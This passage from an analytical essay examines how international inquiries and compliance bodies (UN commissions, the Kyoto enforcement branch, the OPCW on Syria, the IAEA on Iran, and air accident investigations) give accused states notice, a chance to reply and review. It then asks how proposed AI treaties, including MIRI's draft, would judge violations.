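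All three members resigned in July 2025. Pillay (2025) cited age, medical issues and other commitments, and gave 3 November as her last day. Sidoti wrote a day later that Pillay's retirement was an appropriate time to reconstitute the commission, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump crackdown*. Kothari (2025) referred to an understanding with the Council's president that the three would resign together. The United States announced sanctions on Francesca Albanese, the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territory, the day after Pillay resigned, but members told Middle East Eye that they had not resigned out of fear of sanctions. The three were still in office that September, when the commission reported that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza.

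The UN Human Rights Council's *Human Rights Council President appoints Members of the Commission of Inquiry* (2025) names Srinivasan Muralidhar and Florence Mumba as new members and Sidoti as a returning one. Sidoti had told the president he was open to reappointment. Muralidhar, the chair, had been chief justice of an Indian state's high court. Mumba, a Zambian judge, had served on the war crimes tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Cambodia.

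In January 2026 reporters asked Muralidhar about the Board of Peace, a new body set up under a Gaza plan that the Security Council had accepted. He told UN News (2026) that the commission still saw its task as investigating human rights violations. The UN Commission of Inquiry's *Report of the Commission of Inquiry* (2026), issued in May, covers killings and other harm by non-state actors in the Palestinian territory and Israel. Neither the 2006 nor the 2009 resolution, read literally, would have allowed a report on Palestinian armed groups.

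The new members have been at least as critical of Israel as their predecessors. In October they concluded that Israel was continuing to commit genocide in Gaza and had committed the crime against humanity of extermination in the West Bank, according to AFP's *UN probe accuses Israel of 'extermination' in West Bank* (2026). Bakshi (2026), in *Israel Must End War Crimes In Occupied Palestinian Territory*, adds that their report to the General Assembly accused Israeli authorities of torture, rape and persecution. Israel's diplomatic mission accused the investigators of distorting history, as reported in Israel National News' *UN commission accuses Israel of 'extermination'; Israel slams 'misinformation campaign'* (2026).

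Supporters of the commission can point out that two experienced judges joined it and reached much the same view as their predecessors, which suggests that the findings did not depend on Kothari's or Pillay's opinions. Israel can reply that the Council, the mandate and one of the three members are the same, and that a president who wanted a different result would have chosen different people. The change of membership can't settle this, though the new members' agreement would be more persuasive if they had looked at the evidence without knowing what the old ones had found.

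### Nobody has to rule on a complaint

The UN's regulations for "experts on mission", a category that includes commission members, forbid them to make public statements that reflect badly on their integrity, independence or impartiality. According to the official commentary, which Harwood quotes, the Secretary-General or whoever appointed an expert can reprimand the expert or end the appointment.

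Somebody has the power to remove a biased member, but no binding procedure governs its use. The accused state has no right to a decision, and nobody has to apply a particular test, meet a deadline or give reasons. In practice, the complaint goes to the commission, which has to judge a colleague, or to the Council's president. If the president or a predecessor appointed the member, upholding the complaint would mean admitting a mistake.

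The gap is also unfair to the members. Under the UN's 2005 principles on combating impunity, commissioners should lose their seats only for incapacity or unfit behaviour, and only after a fair and impartial procedure. The principles are not binding, and there is no indication that Jaising had such a procedure. Without one, a government that wants a good investigator removed can keep complaining until she becomes a distraction.

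### Four remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. OHCHR already asks candidates to declare their interests before appointment, partly so that the commission can withstand "disingenuous attempts to discredit their work". If Schabas had listed the PLO opinion in August 2014 and the Council had published his answer, Israel could have objected before the work began. But OHCHR doesn't tell commissions to publish these disclosures, and a private disclosure mostly protects the appointing official from surprises. Chinkin's letter and Jaising's interview were already public, so disclosure would have added little. It also can't cover remarks that a member makes later.

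Letting an accused state challenge an investigator before a neutral decision-maker would be a stronger safeguard. Commercial arbitration has a working model in the rules of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission. A party has 15 days to challenge an arbitrator after learning of the problem, and must show "justifiable doubts" about the arbitrator's impartiality or independence. If the other side doesn't agree to the challenge and the arbitrator won't withdraw, an outside authority decides.

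For a UN inquiry, that authority could be a retired international judge whom neither the Council nor the accused state had picked. Norland would have to raise the article about its generals within 15 days of the appointment, so that it could not hold the objection back until just before publication. The investigation could continue while the challenge was decided. Norland should be able to bring a challenge even if it refuses to cooperate with the inquiry, because its refusal does not remove a member's bias. Victims should have the same right, because a commissioner may also be too close to the accused government.

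UN members have tried several times to set up a standing roster, a list of approved people from which to choose investigators. Harwood mentions a General Assembly panel in 1949, a request for a register of experts in 1967 and a provision in the 1991 declaration on fact-finding, none of which caught on. The UN does use rosters for the experts who monitor sanctions and for those who investigate chemical weapons. People join a roster before anyone knows which state they will investigate, so it is harder to choose them for their views on that state. But an official who can pick any three names from a list of two hundred can still easily show favouritism. Drawing the names by lot would prevent that, but it might produce three experts on the same subject.

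The last remedy is to take the appointment away from the accusers. The Human Rights Council already does this to some extent, because its president, rather than the majority that voted for the inquiry, chooses the members after consulting states, campaign groups and OHCHR. But the president is an ambassador of a Council member state. The Security Council has left some appointments to the Secretary-General, whose own reappointment depends on its permanent members. The Article 90 commission is a more independent model. Its president appoints most members of each chamber, which works because states elected the pool of members beforehand.

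Disclosure and a right of challenge would probably achieve the most for the least effort, and neither requires a new institution. But all four remedies cover only the members, who are unpaid and present only part of the time, and not the staff, who gather most of the evidence. For commissions that OHCHR supports, the High Commissioner selects the staff, and OHCHR says their impartiality matters as much as the members'. Any right of challenge should therefore extend at least to the head of the secretariat.

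### Whether experts may have opinions

Anyone who knows enough about a conflict to investigate it has probably said something about it. Frédéric Mégret, whom Harwood cites, observes that organisations sometimes choose people precisely because they are committed to a cause, and advises against applying impartiality too rigorously. Harwood adds that judges can anticipate which topics to avoid, but an academic doesn't know which temporary inquiry she may be asked to join in five years. If the UN excluded everyone with a published opinion, it would lose many of its best candidates and encourage the rest to keep quiet, including some who are just as biased but whose bias would be harder to detect.

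Defenders also argue that people should judge a report by its evidence. If satellite pictures and intercepted orders show that Norland's guns fired on the market, it doesn't matter what the chair once wrote about the generals. This argument works well when the evidence is public, but less well for most commissions, which rely largely on confidential interviews. Readers can't see which witnesses the members disbelieved, which incidents they left out or what they never asked, and those are the decisions a biased member can influence most easily.

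Mégret would consider what exactly the opinion was about, whether the person gave it in a professional or a private capacity, and how long ago. A professor who has written that shelling markets is a war crime has said nothing about Norland, and no one should exclude her. One who has criticised Norland's government in general is a borderline case, and the decision might depend on how recent and how fierce the criticism was. One who has already said that Norland's army shelled this market should not sit on the commission, because she would have to contradict herself in public to find Norland innocent.

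By that test, Jaising should have kept her position, and Chinkin should not have been appointed. The evidence in the Gaza report may still be sound, since three other members signed it. But the UN could have avoided the argument by choosing an equally qualified lawyer who had not signed the letter.

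## How treaty bodies reach findings that carry penalties

The parties to several treaties chose the judges and wrote the procedure before any state was accused. Some of the resulting bodies can take away a state's rights, which no commission of inquiry can do. The bodies with the harshest penalties often give the accused state less protection than other bodies do, although advocates of court-like protections argue that fairness should increase with the harm a finding can cause.

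### The Kyoto enforcement branch

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty of 1997, limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. Its parties adopted a compliance procedure in Montreal in December 2005, before the limits took effect. The text is in UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005). (The UNFCCC is the UN's climate convention, and its secretariat also serves the protocol.)

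The Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee has two branches of ten members each. The facilitative branch advises and helps countries that are struggling to comply. The enforcement branch decides whether an industrialised country has exceeded its emissions limit, broken the reporting rules or failed to qualify for carbon trading. The parties elect the members, who serve in a personal capacity, and those in the enforcement branch must have legal experience. If the enforcement branch can't reach consensus, a decision needs three-quarters of the votes, including a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of the rest, so neither group can rule against a country without support from the other.

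Members of the Kyoto Protocol's Compliance Committee swear an oath of impartiality in the same words as the UN's draft rules of 1970. Under UNFCCC's *Rules of procedure of the Compliance Committee of the Kyoto Protocol* (2022), a country can send evidence of a member's conflict of interest to the head of the secretariat. If the member doesn't step aside, the evidence goes to the full committee, which can exclude the member from the case after hearing their side. The committee is judging a colleague, but the country at least has a procedure for its complaint, which Norland would not have for a complaint about a UN commissioner.

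Most cases start with a team of experts who review a country's emissions figures. If they find a problem, their report goes to the committee together with the country's comments. One party can also accuse another, but must supply corroborating information. The enforcement branch first checks that the question raised is supported by enough information, is not trivial and concerns something the protocol requires. If the case goes ahead, the country receives written notice of the question and the information supporting it.

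Every later step has a deadline, and questions about carbon trading follow a faster track. The last column shows the dates in a case against Croatia that took the faster track.

| Step | Ordinary deadline | Faster track | Croatia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to the committee | None | None | 27 August 2009 |
| Assignment to a branch | 7 days | 7 days | 28 August |
| Preliminary examination | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 8 September |
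| Request for a hearing | 10 weeks from notice | 2 weeks from notice | 25 September |
| Written submission | 10 weeks from notice | 4 weeks from notice | 9 October |
| Hearing | 4 weeks from the request or submission, whichever is later | 2 weeks from the request or submission, whichever is later | 11 October |
| Preliminary finding | 4 weeks from the submission or hearing, whichever is later | 6 weeks from notice or 2 weeks from the hearing, whichever is shorter | 13 October |
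| Further submission | 10 weeks from the preliminary finding | 4 weeks from the preliminary finding | 12 November |
| Final decision | 4 weeks from the further submission | 2 weeks from the further submission | 26 November |
| Appeal | 45 days from learning of the decision | 45 days from learning of the decision | 14 January 2010 |

On the ordinary track, a country that stays silent gets its preliminary finding within 14 weeks of the notice. If it doesn't contest that finding in time, the branch confirms it at once. A country that uses every stage and all the time allowed can make the case last about 36 weeks, or about 15 on the faster track, unless the branch grants extensions. The right of reply therefore doesn't let an accused state delay a finding forever.

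The branch must show the country all the information it considers, say which parts it has considered and invite written comments. Hearings are normally public, and the country can bring experts, but its representatives leave before the members deliberate. The preliminary finding gives reasons, so the country can answer the reasoning as well as the facts. Few commissions of inquiry give accused states comparable protections.

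The Kyoto procedure doesn't specify a standard of proof for the final decision. That probably mattered little, since most of the evidence consisted of a country's own figures and the reviewers' calculations. This evidence was also easy to disclose in full, because nobody risked reprisals for supplying an emissions estimate.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne. It also could not sell allowances until the enforcement branch of the protocol's compliance committee restored its right to do so. Saudi Arabia questioned whether the parties could impose these consequences without amending the protocol, and they never adopted an amendment. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, when its emissions were far above its limit, and left before the branch could judge it.

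### Croatia's appeal

Croatia was still part of Yugoslavia in 1990, the base year for most countries' emissions limits. Much of its electricity then came from power stations in other Yugoslav republics, so its recorded emissions were low, at 31.7 million tonnes. In 2006 the parties to the climate convention let Croatia add 3.5 million tonnes to that figure. Croatia joined the Kyoto Protocol the following year and assumed that the addition also applied under the Protocol. Its limit was 95 per cent of its base-year emissions for each of five years, so the addition would raise its five-year total by about 16.6 million tonnes.

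The expert reviewers rejected the addition. UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010) reproduces the documents that followed. The enforcement branch reasoned that the protocol let former communist countries choose a different base year but not add tonnes to it, and that a decision under the convention did not automatically apply under the protocol. It made its preliminary finding by consensus and confirmed it by nine votes to none, with one abstention. Croatia lost access to carbon trading and had to produce a plan within three months. The branch acknowledged that the break-up of Yugoslavia had left Croatia in an unusual position, but thought only the protocol's parties could address it.

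The case took 13 weeks from referral to final decision. Croatia's written submission arrived only two days before the hearing, and the preliminary finding came two days after the hearing. Those intervals may be long enough to settle what a treaty means, but they would be very short for determining which side fired on a market.

A country can appeal only against a decision relating to its emissions limit, and only if it believes it was denied due process. It is debatable whether a decision about how to calculate the limit qualifies. Croatia appealed anyway, on eight grounds. In most of them, it disputed the branch's reading of the law or complained that Slovenia and Iceland had received concessions without the same scrutiny. Two were more narrowly about procedure.

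The first was about a discussion in 2006, just after the decision in Croatia's favour, in which the European Union's delegation remarked that Croatia could not use the extra tonnes to meet its Kyoto limit. The branch cited the record of that discussion in a footnote to its final decision but did not mention it in the preliminary finding. Croatia objected that it had never had a chance to respond in writing to the branch's understanding of the remark. Croatia did know about the remark, because by its own account the branch had raised it several times. But the objection has some merit, since a preliminary finding protects a country only if it contains everything the final decision will rely on.

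Croatia's other procedural complaint was that an alternate member of the branch had belonged to that EU delegation. He took part in discussing the preliminary finding, but he is not listed among those who adopted it or in the final decision. Croatia had good reason to call this a conflict of interest. But when it appealed, seven weeks after the final decision, it was still only promising to raise the matter with the head of the secretariat.

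Croatia could also have complained that the branch invited advice from three experts who had all served on the team that accused it, and heard from one of them at the meeting where it adopted the preliminary finding. These experts knew the figures best, but using them as advisers weakened the separation between investigator and judge.

The appeal went to a conference of all the protocol's parties, including the EU governments whose delegation had made the remark. Croatia needed three-quarters of the votes, and even then the conference could only send the case back to the branch. The conference did not finish considering the appeal at its 2010 session, and Croatia withdrew it in August 2011, after nearly 19 months. The withdrawal letter gave no reason, as UNFCCC's *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision* (2011) shows. Croatia accepted the reviewers' figures that December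 and regained access to carbon trading in February 2012, according to UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2012).

The suspension had lasted more than two years, and nobody had ruled on whether Croatia received due process. The rules set no deadline for the body that hears the appeal, although they set one for everyone else.

### Who used chemical weapons in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans these weapons. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, during its civil war, but reports of chemical attacks continued. An OPCW fact-finding mission could determine whether a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint mechanism with the OPCW to identify those responsible.

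The three-person panel that led the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism graded its evidence much as El Salvador's truth commission had done. In the report attached to the Mechanism's *Letter dated 24 August 2016 from the Secretary-General* (2016), "overwhelming" evidence was highly convincing, "substantial" evidence was very solid, and "sufficient" evidence was credible and reliable enough for a finding that a party was involved. The last definition is nearly circular, because readers can't learn from it how likely the finding is to be right.

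The panel examined nine attacks. It held Syria's armed forces responsible for releasing toxic substances in Talmenes in 2014 and Sarmin in 2015, according to the United Nations' *Joint Investigative Mechanism Presents Its Third Report to Security Council* (2016). In 2017 it held the government responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, according to SCM's *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017).

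Syria had plenty of opportunity to give its side. The mechanism visited Damascus twice, kept a liaison office there and met Syria's UN ambassador more than 20 times. After the 2016 report, the Syrian Government's *Letter dated 10 October 2016 from the Permanent Representative* (2016) set out its objections, and the Security Council circulated it as an official document. Syria objected that investigators had not visited the sites and that several samples and munition fragments had no proper chain of custody, the record of who has held a piece of evidence since its collection. It said that armed groups controlled the towns and had faked videos. It also objected that the mechanism had rejected the evidence at one impact site as tampered with, yet accepted evidence from a second site in the same incident, and that it had assessed the cases and written the report in under 15 days.

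Some of these criticisms are reasonable. The mechanism itself listed the missing chain of custody and the lack of access as difficulties, and attributed the lack of access to the fighting. It also accepted the fact-finding mission's evidence "as is", without checking its sources or methods, so it could have repeated any mistakes the mission made. The charge of haste is weaker, because the mechanism had spent five months collecting and corroborating information before the final review.

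Syria's main legal argument was that both findings against it rested on the lowest grade of evidence, which it misread as meaning only possibility. Syria also mocked the fact-finding mission for admitting that no single source was especially strong. A stronger objection would have been that the sources were not independent, because the videos and witnesses all came from people under the same armed group's control.

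Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the mechanism's renewal in late 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself, and it set up the Investigation and Identification Team. In the team's first report, the OPCW (2020) found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had carried out three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. It later blamed Syrian forces for a 2018 attack on Saraqeb, according to The Irish Times' *Syrian air force blamed for deadly chlorine attack in Douma* (2023).

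The team cannot decide that a state has broken the treaty, because that power belongs to the OPCW's political organs, which are the 41-member Executive Council and the conference of all members. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the Council's July 2020 session, which had the first report on its agenda. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the places where it had prepared the attacks. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its right to vote and to hold office in the organisation.

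Formally, Syria lost these rights for failing to correct the problem. But the accusation behind the penalty had met only the reasonable-grounds standard, and no one held a further hearing on the evidence or applied a stricter test before the vote. Separating investigators from judges protects an accused state much less if the judges vote without testing the evidence again.

In a text that the United Nations (2020) circulated, critics of the team said Western countries had imposed it in breach of the convention and its principle of consensus. Russia argued that the conference had exceeded its legal powers (*ultra vires*) in its 2018 decision, so no state had to help the team. The consensus argument is fairly weak, because the convention allows a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, and the conference is responsible for reviewing compliance. A better objection is that the members created the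 team during the dispute, when everyone knew which government it would probably accuse. Unlike Croatia, Syria had not agreed to the method before it became a suspect.

### Douma

The best-known dispute concerns an attack on 7 April 2018 in Douma, a city near Damascus that Syrian forces were trying to retake. The OPCW (2023) team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders on residential buildings. One cylinder released chlorine and killed 43 people, whom the team identified by name.

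Syria and Russia had claimed that rebels and rescue workers staged the attack with Western help. In December 2021 the team invited Syria to send evidence, suggest lines of inquiry or meet at a place of its choice. Syria had not replied when the report came out 13 months later. Russia answered a similar request by repeating that the team's mandate was unlawful.

The team still investigated the claim that the attack was staged. It asked whether someone could have spread household bleach or pesticide to imitate a gas attack, brought in bodies from elsewhere or placed the cylinders by hand in existing holes. It considered 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples. Its experts simulated almost 80,000 trajectories, and two outside institutions dropped test cylinders. The team found no reliable information to support the claim. Investigators can do little more than this for a government that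 won't present its own case.

The OPCW team could no longer examine the original cylinders. Syria had said in 2018 that it was keeping them safe for its own investigation, but reported in July 2021 that they had been lost in an attack on a military site. The team did not treat the loss of the cylinders as proof of guilt. It left some questions open, such as whether one or two helicopters were involved and who gave the order.

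The report was less careful about naming individuals. It described information that Syrian officers had discussed using chlorine that evening, and named two senior officers in the supposed chain of requests, but then said it could not corroborate this and had not relied on it. Omitting the names would not have weakened its findings.

Some of the controversy came from two former OPCW inspectors, who disputed the fact-finding mission's 2019 report on Douma. In a leaked engineering assessment, one of them argued that someone had more likely placed the cylinders by hand. An OPCW inquiry found that both men had breached confidentiality and had not seen all the later evidence. Critics were not satisfied, and Robinson, in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, calls the 2023 report another attempt at a cover-up.

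The 2023 team answered the technical point reasonably well by hiring specialists in trajectories and impact speeds who had not worked on the incident before. But the OPCW would probably have faced less suspicion if it had attached the dissenting assessment to the 2019 report and explained why it disagreed, instead of letting the document leak.

Rebels overthrew Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024. In March 2025, the new foreign minister told the OPCW's Executive Council that Syria would destroy whatever remained of Assad's chemical weapons, and inspectors began visiting sites and collecting documents. Flight logs or orders from the old air force could now confirm or contradict the team's findings, including those on Douma. These records would need careful checking, since the new government has as much reason to blame Assad's forces as Assad had to deny their responsibility.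 Investigators rarely gain access to an accused state's archives, so the OPCW should compare what it finds with each published conclusion, including any that prove wrong.

### The IAEA and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors collect samples and records, and its Director General reports the results. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, then decides whether a country has failed to comply. The Board can cut off the agency's assistance and report the country to the Security Council.

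This division lets inspectors describe what they found without having to consider whether the description will lead to sanctions or war. It also leaves the verdict to governments, some of which are the accused state's rivals or allies.

On 31 May 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, reported on several places where Iran had not declared nuclear activities. He concluded that three of these places had been part of an organised, undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June the Board passed a resolution drafted by Britain, France, Germany and the United States. It found that Iran was in non-compliance because it had repeatedly failed since 2019 to cooperate fully on undeclared material and activities. Nineteen states voted for the resolution, while Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against and 11 abstained. The resolution did not find that Iran was building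 a bomb, and the Board did not immediately refer Iran to the Security Council.

Iran objected that the report relied on documents forged by Israel. Israeli agents had taken a large archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, and Israel gave information from it to the IAEA. An accused state has good reason to worry about evidence from an enemy, especially if it cannot examine the originals. In 2008 the agency had already complained that some governments that had supplied documents about Iran's past work would not let it give Iran copies.

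The IAEA's best answer is that it did not rely on the documents alone. Its own inspectors took samples at some of the suspected sites and found particles of processed uranium. Iran suggested that saboteurs might have planted them. That is possible in principle, but Iran was much better placed than the agency to explain who had used the buildings, and the agency did not find its explanations credible. Inspectors can reasonably use information from a rival to decide where to look, but it should not support a finding until evidence outside the rival's control corroborates it.

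The standard of proof is also unusual. Under Iran's agreement with the agency, the Board may act if inspectors are "not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons, so doubt can be enough, and in effect the state has to remove it. This burden is easier to defend for nuclear material, because the state promised in advance to account for all of it. It would be unfair to a government accused of a massacre, which may be unable to prove that its soldiers were elsewhere. The agreement gives the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board, but sets no deadline and excludes such a finding from arbitration.

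Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote, and Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way. The resolution may not have caused the attack, since Israel's prime minister said he had ordered preparations the previous November. But the episode shows how much can depend on a finding that no court will review. Grossi said publicly after the attack that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Many people who had heard of the resolution probably missed that qualification.

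### Comments on air accident reports

Aviation has one of the simplest rights of reply. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the rules for accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The only purpose of these investigations is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability.

The country where an aircraft crashes normally investigates. Before publishing its report, it must send a draft to other countries, including those where companies designed, built and operated the aircraft, and they have 60 days to comment. The investigators must then either amend the report to include the substance of the comments or, if the commenting country wishes, attach the comments to the report.

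States therefore get a firm chance to comment even though the report carries no penalty. It helps that many states expect both to investigate and to be investigated, since a country that investigates a foreign airliner one year may have to respond to a draft report about its own airline the next.

However, nobody enforces the rule. In 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. American accident investigators agreed that Boeing's flight control software had contributed to the crash, but thought Ethiopia's draft report neglected the crew's actions. The Americans said the final report of December 2022 contained only a link to an outdated version of their comments, and they published the full comments themselves.

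The arrangement also depends heavily on trust in the investigating country. When Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, Iran led the accident investigation. Ukraine could point out gaps in the report through its comments, but it could not force Iran to hand over military records.

### Whether protection should grow with the penalty

| | Kyoto enforcement branch | OPCW team on Syria | IAEA and Iran | Annex 13 |
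|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Written question with the information behind it | Requests for information about listed attacks | Inspectors' questions and reports | Draft report |
| Disclosure | All information considered | Published report, partly blacked out | Inspectors' reports; suppliers can restrict documents | Draft report |
| Reply | In writing, at a hearing, and after the preliminary finding | Invitations to meet or send evidence | "Every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board | 60 days for comments |
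| Standard of proof | None stated | Reasonable grounds to believe | Inability to rule out diversion can be enough | None stated |
| Decision-maker | Ten elected experts | Investigators on facts, member states on compliance | 35 governments | The investigating country |
| Heaviest consequence | Smaller allowance, no carbon trading | Loss of voting rights | Report to the Security Council | None |
| Review | Appeal to all parties, for some decisions | No appeal | No appeal or arbitration | None, but comments can go in the report |

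Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country accused of miscounting its emissions got a hearing and a reasoned preliminary finding, while a country accused of gassing civilians or hiding uranium faces a vote by other governments. This is partly because Kyoto's enforcement branch had little secret evidence to protect. Governments also seem more willing to let independent experts judge their carbon accounts than their security. The severity of the penalties can't explain the difference.

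Whether a state has broken a rule and what others should do about it are separate questions. There is a respectable argument for leaving the second to governments in security cases, because a panel of lawyers is badly placed to judge whether referring a case is more dangerous than holding back. In June 2025, for example, the IAEA's Board could find Iran in breach without referring it. But the Board answers both questions, and so do the OPCW's political organs. A state's friends can then vote that it did nothing wrong because they dislike the likely penalty, and its enemies can vote that it broke the rule because they want it penalized.

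The process would be fairer if investigators established the facts, an independent panel decided whether they amounted to a breach, and governments chose the response. The panel could require stronger proof than the investigators needed to publish. With such a panel, the OPCW team could still have reported on Ltamenah at the standard of reasonable grounds, but Syria would have had a hearing on the evidence before losing its vote. Governments that dislike the idea would object that a panel adds months and that a guilty state would boycott it. Deadlines like Kyoto's would limit the delay fairly well, and a panel can decide in a state's absence.

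Annex 13 shows that notice and a chance to comment need not depend on the penalty. But as the penalty increases, the people who decide should be more independent and require stronger proof, and there should be a greater chance of review.

Review of a finding can also be independent. In May 2025 the ICAO Council, a body of 36 states, found Russia responsible under the Chicago Convention for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. Dutch accident investigators had earlier identified the type of missile without assigning blame. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September, as the convention allows, so judges who had no part in the investigation or the vote can examine the decision.

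Under the Chicago Convention, an appeal suspends most Council decisions, whereas under the Kyoto rules the decision against Croatia stayed in force during its appeal. Suspension allows a guilty state to appeal just to postpone a penalty, but without it an innocent state can suffer the penalty for years. It seems sensible to keep a penalty in force during an appeal if it is easy to reverse, as a ban on carbon trading mostly is, and to suspend it if the damage would be permanent. In both cases the reviewers should have their own deadline.

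## What proposed AI agreements say about judging violations

Croatia and Syria lost rights under treaties that already had somebody to judge them. As of December 2026, no treaty in force limits how powerful an AI system a state may build, so no international body can find a state in breach of such a limit. Several proposals exist, however, and the people drafting them are choosing a procedure before anyone knows which state will be the first to face it.

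### Obligations that already exist

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding treaty of its kind and counted 21 signatories in June 2026, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China. It also reported that the European Union ratified the convention on 15 May.

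According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the Council of Europe's AI convention enters into force three months after five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members. In June the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed ratification by the EU, which is not a member, but no date of entry into force. The convention is probably not in force in December, because the missing ratifications would have had to arrive by the end of August.

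The convention would not help much in judging accusations. Its parties promise to keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence and most research on unreleased systems, so a secret training run would usually fall outside it. Parties report to a conference of the parties and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose. The conference can make recommendations, but it cannot rule that a state broke the convention.

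Two European courts can rule against states over AI, but only under their general powers, and neither could stop a government from secretly building a dangerous model. The European Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to apply the EU AI Act, after telling the government what it is accused of and letting it reply. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated a protester's rights by using facial recognition to identify him and arrest him on the Moscow metro.

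The United States and China, which lead in AI, have not gone beyond talks. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and to open a channel for handling AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the White House's announcement, which refers to "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and that of China's State Council, which refers to "AI incidents". Such a channel can work without an agreed definition of an incident, but a treaty that punished a state for hiding one would need that definition.

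Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how that will work. Six AI companies also signed an accord with Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and binds no government.

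### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs). Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and either country's inspectors could refuse.

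The treaty would have an Executive Council, at first with only the United States and China as members, and a technical body to run the monitoring. Suppose a neighbour accuses Norland of a secret training run. Under Article XI, Norland has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to provide "clarification". If that doesn't satisfy the neighbour, the council can gather documents and hold closed technical sessions. If it "determines there was a violation", it can order extra monitoring, make Norland give up its chips, call for sanctions or recommend an attack.

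Norland would therefore get notice and a short right of reply. But the articles on the council, inspections, disputes and the use of force set no standard of proof for the council's finding. They also give Norland no hearing, no draft finding to answer, no way to challenge a biased decision-maker and no appeal. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It website, acknowledges that its authors are "not well-versed in international law". Scher and colleagues studied arms control treaties closely, but they borrowed more from them on monitoring than on judging.

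The council decides by consensus. That would presumably apply to findings of violation too, so China could block a finding against China and the United States one against itself. Norland, which has no seat, could block nothing. The same rule covers challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Scher and colleagues modelled these on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but reversed its voting rule. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it, whereas under MIRI's draft one objection from either power is enough. (States have never actually used the chemical weapons version.)

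Under Article II, unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", and the article offers no way to rebut the assumption. This has some merit because a government's intent is very hard to prove, as the genocide cases showed. It also means inspectors do not have to guess how capable a half-trained model would have become. But the assumption would still apply if Norland had exceeded the limit through a counting error or because a company hid the run from its own regulator.

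The assumption matters most under Article XII, which lets any party take "protective actions" against a state on "credible evidence" that it is trying to build superintelligence. These can include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. The attacker should normally try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council first, except in emergencies, and must publish a statement naming the activities and assets it has targeted. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably veto any criticism of its own attack.

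Scher and colleagues defend acting early on the grounds that completing a superintelligence could be irreversible, and they set short deadlines partly so that states would wait for a ruling before using force. If they are right about the danger, a year of hearings would be far too long. But an air strike on the wrong building is also irreversible, and the draft's standard for this most severe response, "credible evidence", is its vaguest. It could mean anything from one informant to several independent sources.

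### Certifying states instead of accusing them

An older proposal would have avoided accusations over particular training runs. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues suggested an International AI Organization that would certify states that supervise their AI companies properly. Members could refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified states, and could stop selling those states specialised chips. The organization was modelled on bodies including the UN's aviation agency and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how well countries fight money laundering.

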